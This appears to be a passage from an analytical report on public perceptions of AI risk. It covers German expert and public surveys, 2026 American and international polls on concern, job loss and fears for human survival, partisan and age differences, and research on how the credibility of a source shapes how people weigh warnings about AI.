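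The two ratings together explained 96.4% of the variation in overall evaluations. But this analysis again uses averages, so it describes differences between statements, not between people. Benefit may also have carried more weight partly because the questions used "useful" and "positive", which are close in meaning and whose ratings correlated at 0.90.

Perceived benefit does more than perceived risk to explain why Germans preferred some uses of AI to others, but risk accounts for most of their dislike of the list as a whole, which they rated −20 on average. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding average rating gives −0.504 × 34.7 = −17.5 for risk and 0.710 × −5.2 = −3.7 for benefit.

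### How experts and the public weigh risk against benefit

For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany, to rate the same statements. On average, the experts rated the statements as more likely than the public did (25 versus 13), less risky (19 versus 35) and more useful (15 versus −5).

This time the researchers ran the regression on people, using each person's average ratings across the 15 statements.

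| Group | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Risk relative to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | −0.361 | 0.703 | 0.51 |
| Experts | −0.195 | 0.623 | 0.31 |

The public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit when judging AI overall, and the experts gave it about a third as much. For a member of the public, about 5 more points of perceived benefit would offset 10 more points of perceived risk. For an expert, about 3 would. Experts also see less risk in AI to begin with. Even if information brought the two groups to agree on how risky AI is, they could still disagree about whether it is worth it.

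Brauner and colleagues' significance test compares the groups' overall evaluations, not the weights. But the difference between the two risk weights is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear. The experts were a convenience sample, recruited largely through the researchers' contacts. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78% were men. Older people in the public sample saw more risk in AI, so age may explain some of the gap between the groups.

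The experts were much less inclined than the public to expect that AI would destroy humanity (−76 against −20) or escape human control (−24 against 18). But they saw more risk in AI favouring certain groups of people (62 against 38) and in AI writing the news independently (70 against 50). Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so these figures are rough. They also predate the incidents of 2026 and are a poor guide to what AI researchers now think about loss of control.

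People in some countries may not give benefit more weight than risk. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 60 people in China and 52 in Germany about the same 71 statements. The Chinese participants gave risk and benefit almost equal weight (−0.463 and +0.484), while the Germans again gave benefit much more (−0.337 and +0.715). However, the samples are too small and informal to represent either country.

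### Dread and the unknown, one quality at a time

Carbone and colleagues report only the combined dread and unknown scores, so their results don't show which of the qualities behind a factor are responsible for a high score. Those scores concern chatbots and image generators. The placement of the advanced systems that developers warn about is mostly inferred.

Control is the quality with the best evidence. The Germans leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI within ten years, and they considered this one of the riskier futures. When Brauner and colleagues asked them to pick one priority for governing AI, 45% picked human control and supervision, followed by transparency at 13%. These answers are about humanity's control over AI, whereas on the psychometric scale people rate whether those exposed can control the risk to themselves. For advanced AI, that rating is still inferred,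 though the inference is easy.

Evidence on catastrophic potential is more indirect. The Basel participants rated whether AI kills people one at a time or in large numbers, but in 2022 and without a description of the system. The Italian participants judged whether few or many people are exposed, which doesn't measure deaths, since many people could use a chatbot without any of them dying. The German participants responded to a statement that already described the destruction of humanity, and they tended to think it wouldn't happen. None of this shows how readily catastrophe comes to mind when people think about AI.

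People choose to open a chatbot, but they could not opt out of a system that had escaped its developers' control, so they would probably rate the risk from advanced AI as involuntary. The German ratings give this some support. AI that other people impose, such as an AI judge (65) or an AI that decides on hiring and firing (58), seemed far riskier than a personal helper (2), though these uses also have higher stakes.

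Even if people see AI as involuntary and uncontrollable, those qualities may not make them dread it. Voluntariness barely predicted perceived risk in 1978. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For two of these four risks, control and voluntariness formed a third factor, separate from dread.

Neither the Basel nor the Italian questionnaire included observability, although it is part of Slovic's unknown factor. The closest evidence is from Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026). *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* gave 960 Americans scenarios, modelled on real incidents, about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with the developer, such as problems in how it collects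 data. Some of AI's risks are therefore hard for people to observe. But a hazard scores high on the unknown factor when people believe it is hard to observe, and someone who has overlooked a risk has no such belief about it. Any claim about whether people think the dangers of advanced AI would be hidden is an inference.

Delay is hard to apply to AI. People exposed to asbestos breathe in the fibres and fall ill decades later, whereas exposure to an AI system that nobody has built yet is still to come. The Basel question, whether death from the risk is immediate or delayed, doesn't distinguish these two kinds of delay. Brauner and colleagues set the same ten-year horizon for every statement, so their data can't show how the length of the delay would affect people's ratings.

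The last quality is scientific disagreement. The Basel and Italian researchers both asked whether science or experts know the risk, which is different from asking whether experts disagree about it. Experts can each be confident and still contradict one another, as the heads of AI and chip companies did in September 2026. None of these researchers asked whether the public notices such disputes, or whether the disputes make AI more frightening. A high rating for advanced AI on this quality is therefore also only an inference.

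### One word for two hazards

"AI" can mean a chatbot that helps with homework or a future system that escapes human control. Suppose everyone would give the chatbot a dread rating of 2 and the future system a 7. If half the participants rate "AI" with the chatbot in mind and half with the future system in mind, the average is 4.5, a rating no participant would give to either.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret. If the share of people who think of the future system rises from 20% to 40%, the average goes from 3 to 4, even though nobody has changed their mind about either kind of AI. A developer's warning in the news could lead more people to think of the future system, and a researcher who had only the averages would conclude that people had become more afraid.

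The German ratings suggest that the difference is large in practice. Perceived risk was 55 points higher for AI that humans can't control than for AI as a personal helper, while the average expert and the average member of the public differed by only 15 points. Some people may be thinking of robots instead. Brauner and colleagues cite a British survey in which a quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots.

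Carbone and colleagues reduced the problem by defining generative AI and naming familiar products. Even so, participants' ratings of its overall risk varied more than their ratings of any of the other six hazards (standard deviation 1.55). Some participants may have been thinking beyond the chatbots in the definition, but it is equally possible that people disagree about how risky chatbots are.

Researchers can avoid mixing today's AI with the systems in developers' warnings by asking about each separately. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) partly does this. In its survey, participants rate their concern about 12 named risks, then rate ten realistic applications without any mention of the risks behind them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and compared them by domain, including healthcare,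 education, security and self-driving cars, but this mostly separates present-day uses from one another. To separate today's AI from the systems developers warn about, the same people would have to rate both on the same scales.

### Whether using AI makes it seem less risky

People who use AI might come to see it as less risky, either because it becomes familiar or because they like it (the affect heuristic). The evidence so far is mostly correlational, and much of it measures knowledge or confidence instead of use.

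Brauner and colleagues measured "AI readiness", roughly how well people think they understand AI and can work with it. Germans with higher readiness saw somewhat less risk (a correlation of −0.18) and more benefit (0.27). The link with risk remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender and general comfort with technology, but all four traits together explained only 6% of the differences in perceived risk. The researchers also cite a meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues (2024), which found that familiarity goes with lower perceived risk for AI built for specific tasks.

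Knowing about AI and using it may affect people's views of it differently. Li and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognize its benefits.

The Italian data also suggest that AI can become more familiar without becoming less frightening. Carbone and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their dread and unknown ratings. The group with the highest self-rated expertise in cybersecurity rated generative AI as less unknown than the group with the lowest did (4.07 against 4.52), but dreaded it more (4.67 against 4.10). This is only suggestive, since the expert group had 37 members, those same ratings defined the groups, and knowing about cybersecurity isn't the same as using AI.

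None of these researchers assigned people at random to use AI, so they can't rule out that fear keeps people from using it. This problem may be getting worse as use spreads. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public in 2025, recruited mainly through mailing lists and social media. More than half used chatbots in their free time. When most people use a technology, those who still don't are more likely to have a reason for avoiding it, and fear may be one.

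A better test would give a random half of a sample regular access to a chatbot for several months, then ask everyone how much they worry about chatbots and, separately, about future systems. Access could easily make people worry less about chatbots but more about future systems, since someone who finds a chatbot harmless may also be impressed by its abilities and worry more about what will come after it.

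## What the public fears from AI, and how strongly

More Americans view AI negatively than positively, however pollsters word the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026, all with probability samples. He left out polls of opt-in panels because their errors can be very large. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

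### Five surveys and the middle answer

Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited, compared with 37% and 18% in 2021.

Three of the surveys in Roser's comparison show how much the available answers matter.

| Survey (2026) | Sample | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
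|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488, online | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Bentley-Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270, online | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397, by telephone | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 55% | none | 34% |

The other two were a survey of 1,320 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (16 June to 19 July) and one of 2,545 adults by Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* (9–13 October). Strong opinions were mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

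Pew's five-to-one ratio is so high in large part because the survey offers a middle answer. Without it, if the 37% who chose it split evenly, the result would be 70.5% to 27.5%, or about 2.6 to one. Quinnipiac, which offers no middle answer, found 1.6 to one. Negative answers outnumber positive ones either way, but the Pew ratio mainly reflects how rare enthusiasts are. Many people who chose the middle answer would probably give a positive one if they had to choose a side.

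The wording of Pew's question has also changed. In 2021, before asking it, Pew explained that AI programs learn tasks people normally do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. This fairly tame description may have made some respondents less worried than the term "artificial intelligence" alone would today.

### Stable average, moving groups

Nearly all of the rise in Pew's figure happened between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were mainly concerned went from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT had been out for only about two weeks at the time of the 2022 survey. The national figure has hardly moved since 2023, but McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, find large changes in opposite directions among different age groups.

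| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

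Most young adults use chatbots, so unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain their worry. McClain and Park note that young adults are as likely to say the tools hurt their creativity as help it. Using AI may reassure some people, but it clearly hasn't reassured this generation as a whole.

Gallup and Pew show different national trends. The share of Gallup respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, while the share of Pew respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed within two points. Both can be accurate, because someone can stop expecting AI to do more harm than good and still feel more concerned than excited about it.

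### Fear for human survival

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that Public First conducted for Politico. Of the 2,064 American adults surveyed online from 13 to 15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. This includes 17% who called the risk "almost certain", 20% who called it "significant" and 26% who called it moderate. The poll began the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown.

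Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned, because everyone would die. Someone else may think extinction quite likely but centuries away, and not worry at all. Quinnipiac's wording is also easy to agree with, because "could potentially threaten" covers even remote possibilities. Roser reasonably takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival, but they may consider that risk tiny. The Germans whom Brauner and colleagues surveyed also rated the destruction of humanity as risky while thinking it unlikely.

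"Moderate risk" sounds more like a statement about likelihood, but it has no fixed meaning. Suppose an analyst decides that "almost certain" means 95%, "significant" 50% and "moderate" 20%, and that everyone else would say 2%. The average respondent then puts the chance of destruction at

0.17 × 95 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.26 × 20 + 0.37 × 2 ≈ 32%.

With 90%, 20%, 5% and 0%, which are just as defensible, the average is about 21%. If everyone else saw less than a moderate risk, the middle respondent said "moderate", so the median is 20% under the first set of numbers and 5% under the second. The same answers can therefore produce a "public forecast" of 5% to 32%.

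A pollster who wanted a forecast would have to ask respondents for a probability and a date. The 63% in the Politico poll is a share of respondents, so it can't be compared with Musk's estimate of a 20% chance of annihilation. Even if every respondent had given a probability, the average would be weak evidence about the actual danger, because most people have no special knowledge of future AI systems and nobody can check how accurately they predict extinctions.

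The 17% figure for "almost certain" calls for particular caution because careless or insincere answers can inflate the apparent popularity of an extreme view in an opt-in poll, as Roser's Holocaust example shows. If Public First used an opt-in panel, the same could have happened here. The poll's published margin of error of 2.2 points wouldn't reveal this problem, since it is just what the standard formula gives for a simple random sample of 2,064 people. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC published a margin of 2.9 points for a slightly larger probability sample the same month, presumably because they allowed for the imprecision that weighting adds.

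The two September polls are still good evidence that the idea of AI ending humanity has spread beyond specialists. A quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents said they had little or no concern about it. The polls are less informative about how many people think it will happen.

### Misuse, runaway agents, jobs and privacy

More people worry about what humans will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Only 2% volunteered that neither would happen. German respondents in Brauner and colleagues' survey ranked the two dangers in the same order.

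Autonomous AI came second when Quinnipiac asked Americans which of two dangers they feared more, but the 33% who chose it exclude anyone who fears both and fears the other more. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is the danger developers' recent warnings have concentrated on.

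In the AP-NORC poll, conducted from 24 to 28 September, 2,140 adults from NORC's randomly recruited AmeriSpeak panel rated several priorities for the government separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only around half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Ratings like these can show what people don't care much about, but not whether they care more about jobs or human control, because a respondent can call both extremely important.

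Americans are unusually united in expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a higher Bentley-Gallup figure of nearly eight in ten, although that question covered only the next decade. It would be odd for more people to expect job losses within ten years than within twenty, so the difference more likely arises because Pew let people say they were not sure, which 14% did, or because respondents pay little attention to the time horizon.

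Many people expect these job losses to be deliberate. In a CBS News poll of 13–15 May (CBS News, 2026), 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI in order to replace human workers. But 71% thought the companies were also trying to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must have held both views, since the two shares add up to 149%.

Privacy ranks higher in some polls than in the developers' warnings. A Fox News poll released on 23 April asked voters whether AI mostly helps or hurts various parts of life (Balara, 2026).

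| | Hurts | Helps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 63% | 13% | 50 |
| Creating jobs in the US | 56% | 21% | 35 |
| The national economy | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| People's daily lives | 38% | 33% | 5 |
| Their own personal lives | 30% | 26% | 4 |

Voters were far more pessimistic about the country's jobs than about their own lives. Personal experience of harm therefore probably explains only part of the public's worry, and news reports and developers' statements may also influence it. The last row also shows how sensitive such results are to wording. Only 30% of voters told Fox that AI mostly hurts their own lives, but 53% of adults told Quinnipiac in September that it would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Fox asked about the present, while Quinnipiac asked about the future. Also, 44% of the voters in the Fox poll chose neither "helps" nor "hurts", but only 13% of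 Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion.

People also worry about the privacy of their health data. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that about half of adults in Pew's June survey thought AI would make patients' health information less secure. 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Most were open to its use for administrative work if a human checked the results.

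The evidence on children is thinner. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who regularly uses AI to prepare her lessons, told the Associated Press that children and teenagers needed protection from it. Someone can find AI useful and still fear its effect on others, but one interview can't establish how common that fear is. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said his main concern was job losses, including his own. He also brought up the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Lack of control is part of the dread factor, and he seems to feel it about self-driving trucks as much as about killer robots.

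Some of the highest figures come from questions that combine many of these fears. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in September, 73% of American adults worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). "Serious harm" could mean mass unemployment, a wave of fraud or the end of humanity, and the question measures confidence in the companies as well as fear of the technology. Far fewer, 39%, said in the same poll that AI was having a negative effect on society, while 11% said the effect was positive and the remaining half were unsure or did not answer.

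### Democrats, Republicans and differences by sex

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but Democrats' concern has grown in every period for which the Pew Research Center published figures. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, when the national figure was 52%. Pew (2025) reported that this share had reached 51% by 2025, while the Republican share had fallen by 9 points. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned.

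The reversal coincided with Donald Trump replacing Joe Biden as president in January 2025. Trump has made American dominance in AI a national goal. Partisans often adopt the positions of their party's leaders and oppose those of the other side, which would fit the timing. But Pew's figures don't show why the reversal happened, and Democrats had already become much more worried between 2021 and 2023, under Biden.

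The gap varies by question. The widest gaps in the table below come from AP-NORC and from an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, which YouGov describes in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The job-loss figures come from an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, which da Costa reports in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*.

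| Poll and answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC: AI is developing "too fast" | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Economist/YouGov: the risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: concerned about job losses | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| Politico: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |

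The parties are closest on how AI in daily life makes people feel. They are much further apart on AI's speed, perhaps because President Trump opposes a slowdown and saying AI is moving "too fast" sounds like supporting one. Timing may also matter, since Pew finished its survey in June, before the September argument about slowing down. Yet the Politico poll, taken during that argument, found a gap of only 10 points on the risk of AI destroying humanity. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, even though the president dismissed such fears.

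The parties differ more in the share of people who answer "very serious" than in general concern, so combining "very" and "somewhat" answers can make the parties look more alike than they are.

Age differences can also reverse depending on how the question is worded. Pew found in June that people aged 65 and over were slightly more likely than those under 30 to be mainly concerned (59% against 55%), but AP-NORC found more worry among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. One possible reason is that older people dislike AI in everyday life but are less bothered by the pace of its development. Pew's June survey offers some support for this, since people 65 and over were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to call American leadership in AI extremely or very important.

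Women tend to be more worried about AI than men. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, women were among the groups particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, along with older people, people with less education and those who used the internet less often (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). Pew found in June 2026 that 50% of American men, but only 36% of American women, thought it highly important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Women may therefore see a slowdown as less of a sacrifice, regardless of how dangerous they think AI is.

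### Concern outside the United States

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about it, the highest shares of any country. South Korea (16%) and India (19%) had the lowest, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

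Pew expanded the survey to 37 countries in 2026. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries and is growing in some places. The median share who were mainly concerned was 37%, and only in Israel did more people feel mainly excited than mainly concerned, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). This median includes 12 more countries than the earlier one, so the rise from 34% to 37% doesn't show that the world became more worried. Australia (53%) moved just ahead of the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%), according to a summary by the Russian news agency АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), but a one-point difference between national samples is too small to rank countries.

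Americans who expect AI to leave fewer jobs in 20 years are not necessarily afraid of it. In 2026, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country, the same share as Australians and more than the 71% of Americans. But only 16% of South Koreans had been more concerned than excited about AI a year earlier. Opinion may have changed in between, but such a large difference suggests that many South Koreans expect AI to replace workers and are still excited about it.

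People in poorer countries are less likely to expect AI to reduce jobs, partly because more of them are unsure. In the median country, 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, and 25% were not sure. TechSpot notes that in many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect fewer jobs, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. In Nigeria, 27% expected more jobs and 26% expected fewer. If uncertainty explains much of the difference, pessimism could rise in these countries just because more people hear about AI and form an opinion.

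A Gallup survey published five days after Pew's seems to contradict it. Gallup also polled 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. In 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, adds that worry was still high in Western countries.

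Gallup and Pew may have chosen different countries, but their questions also differ in ways that could produce opposite headline results. Excitement is a stronger emotion than a positive feeling. A Nigerian office worker who finds AI useful and hopes it will help the country, but isn't thrilled by it, could report positive feelings to Gallup and tell Pew that she is equally concerned and excited. Pew also asks about the increased use of AI, which may make people think about change and the worries that come with it. Gallup's question about daily life counted only people who were aware of AI, so those with no opinion could not keep the positive share below half. Together, the surveys suggest that much of the world has mixed but fairly hopeful feelings about AI, and that the United States and several other rich countries are more worried.

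### AI as a voting issue

People can tell a pollster that AI is important without weighing it against prices, health care and other issues, as they must when they vote. The AP-NORC question about the government's priorities concerned AI alone, so a person could rate human control as extremely important and never think of it when choosing a candidate. To measure how much AI affects people's votes, a pollster would have to ask them to rank it against other issues or choose between candidates who differ on it.

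AI featured in the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections, with data centres prominent in several major races. President Trump was vulnerable on AI, since 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of it. But about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, according to Ortutay and Sanders. So almost six in ten had no reason based on AI to prefer one party to the other, however worried they were about it.

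Loyal supporters were only a little more confident. About half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each party said neither was. The president's opposition to regulation frustrated Stewart, the Utah teacher, but she didn't think the Democrats would do better. Such voters may still respond to an individual candidate with a clear position on AI, especially where a data centre has made AI a local issue.

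## How the source of a warning changes its weight

Most people can't check claims about advanced AI themselves, so they rely partly on who is making them. Source credibility is an audience's judgement of how likely a speaker is to know the truth (expertise) and to tell it (trustworthiness). People may rate the head of an AI company high on expertise but much lower on trustworthiness.

### The same article from Oppenheimer and from *Pravda*

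Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. The articles covered four disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine and whether television would close cinemas. Some students read the submarine article under the name of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the atomic bomb, and others read it under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of the students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

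The students first gave their opinions five days before reading the articles, in what looked like an unrelated survey. They gave them again right after reading and, without notice, four weeks later. Only 61 students attended all three sessions. Each read four articles, two from trusted sources and two from distrusted ones, giving 122 readings of each kind. The net change below is the share of readings after which a student moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the share after which a student moved away from it.

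| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net change of opinion, straight after | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change of opinion, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Facts known out of four, straight after | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Facts known out of four, four weeks later | 2.58 | 2.67 |

Students learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, but at first they were much less willing to accept a distrusted source's conclusions. The gap varied by topic. The net change in opinion on submarines was 36% when the source was Oppenheimer and zero when it was *Pravda*. On cinemas, a film-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

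Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss call the delayed rise in agreement with distrusted sources a "sleeper effect". They suggest that readers reject an article from a source they distrust but still learn its content, and later recall the content without thinking of the source. Among students who had disagreed with a distrusted source beforehand, 93% could name it right after reading, but only 55% could a month later.

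The evidence that the gap closed is stronger than the evidence that agreement with distrusted sources rose. The significance test compares the two kinds of source, and the 7.4-point rise is only about nine readings out of 122.

If the same thing happens with AI, someone who dismissed Amodei's September essay as a sales pitch might find rogue agents quite plausible by October. But Hovland and Weiss didn't expect a sleeper effect when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that people think of both together. People who follow the industry may connect Amodei with AI risk in this way.

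The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of a source's expertise from that of its perceived honesty. Oppenheimer knew more about atomic engines than *Pravda*'s editors, and American students in 1951 also thought him more honest. Since no group read an unsigned article, it is also unclear whether the trusted names added to an article's effect or the distrusted names reduced it.

Credibility may also matter more to some listeners than to others. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, Chaiken (1980) had students read a message from a likable or an unlikable speaker who gave either two or six arguments. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their minds more when they read six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them, but it swayed students who expected to discuss a different topic. Likability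 isn't the same as credibility, but the result suggests that a voter with little interest in AI will rely more on who is speaking, while a person whose job is at stake will look harder at the argument.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Even a speaker with a bad reputation can be convincing when he argues against his own interests. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. He had little to gain from it, so listeners couldn't easily attribute his opinion to self-interest.

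The psychologist Harold Kelley described this reasoning with two principles. Discounting means listeners give a statement less weight as evidence when they can think of another reason for the speaker to make it. Augmentation means they give it more weight when the speaker had a reason to say the opposite.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tested both principles with a story about a polluted river. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the design. A small town's main employer could overhaul its waste disposal at once, which might ruin its finances, or change gradually, which might pollute the river for good. A mayoral candidate gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned whether he had previously sided with industry or with environmentalists. Others learned whether his audience was company workers or a crowd of environmentalists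 and businessmen who depended on tourism.

The speech persuaded people more when it went against what they had been led to expect, as when the lawyer had a background in industry or was addressing the company's workers. When it matched their expectations, their opinion of him depended on why. If he had an environmentalist past, they thought he was sincere but doubted that he saw the issue accurately, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. If he was speaking to environmentalists, they suspected him of telling the audience what it wanted to hear, a reporting bias, and he seemed insincere as well as wrong.

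The distinction is useful for AI because people often argue about whether developers believe their own warnings. Someone could accept that Amodei is sincere and still discount what he says because he has spent years among people who worry about AI. Evidence of sincerity, such as a warning made before a company had anything to sell, counters only the suspicion of reporting bias.

The size of these effects is less clear. Wood cites nine earlier studies, including the one with the criminal, in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and changed more minds. But she notes that the predicted effects did not always appear. In a study by Koeske and Crano (1968), a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility, yet was as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations. Defying expectations may help a speaker more than meeting them hurts.

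Wood also suspected that surprise may not help a speaker whose position is very far from the listener's own. The listener may refuse to believe that the facts led the speaker there and look for another explanation. A forecast of human extinction is very far from most people's everyday assumptions, so they might not believe even a speaker with nothing to gain.

### When a company claims good intentions

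A company can also lose credibility through the reasons it gives for its position. In *Just say what they expect you to say*, Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2009) studied arguments about capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. They hypothesized that people trust an organization more when it uses the arguments they expect from it. People expect an oil company to care about profit, so if it gives only environmental reasons for supporting carbon storage, they may conclude that it is hiding something.

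This is consistent with the story of the criminal, even though he gained credibility by being unexpected. He surprised people with his position, which would hurt him if others adopted it. The oil company's position may serve its interests. Only its stated motive is surprising, and a company can claim a noble motive without giving anything up.

If Terwel and colleagues are right, an AI company that asks for regulation would do better to mention what it stands to gain. Altman came close to doing this with his argument about maintaining confidence in American AI companies. That confidence obviously benefits OpenAI, so listeners have less reason to look for a hidden motive. An appeal to the future of humanity invites more suspicion, even when it is just as sincere.

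### Trust in those who manage a hazard

AI developers describe the danger of systems that they also build and decide how to control. Researchers studying trust have mostly asked people how much they trust whoever manages a hazard, rather than whoever describes it.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, had 91 people judge 25 technologies and activities. Those who trusted the authorities more saw lower risks and greater benefits, but only for hazards the participants knew little about. An intuitive explanation is that people rely on their trust in the people in charge when they can't judge a risk themselves, as seems to be the case with AI.

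A much larger repeat of the study found the opposite. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands about 33 risks, using an analysis plan published in advance. Trust and perceived risk were compared in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread. One extra standard deviation of trust was associated with 0.15 standard deviations less perceived risk when people felt they knew little about a hazard, and 0.18 less when they felt they knew a lot. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and it persisted when the researchers used the original 25 hazards and the original method.

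The study did not include AI among its 33 risks, but its results leave little reason to assume that trust matters more for AI just because people find it hard to understand. The overall effect of trust was also modest. A person's average trust and average perceived risk had a correlation of −0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the differences between people in perceived risk.

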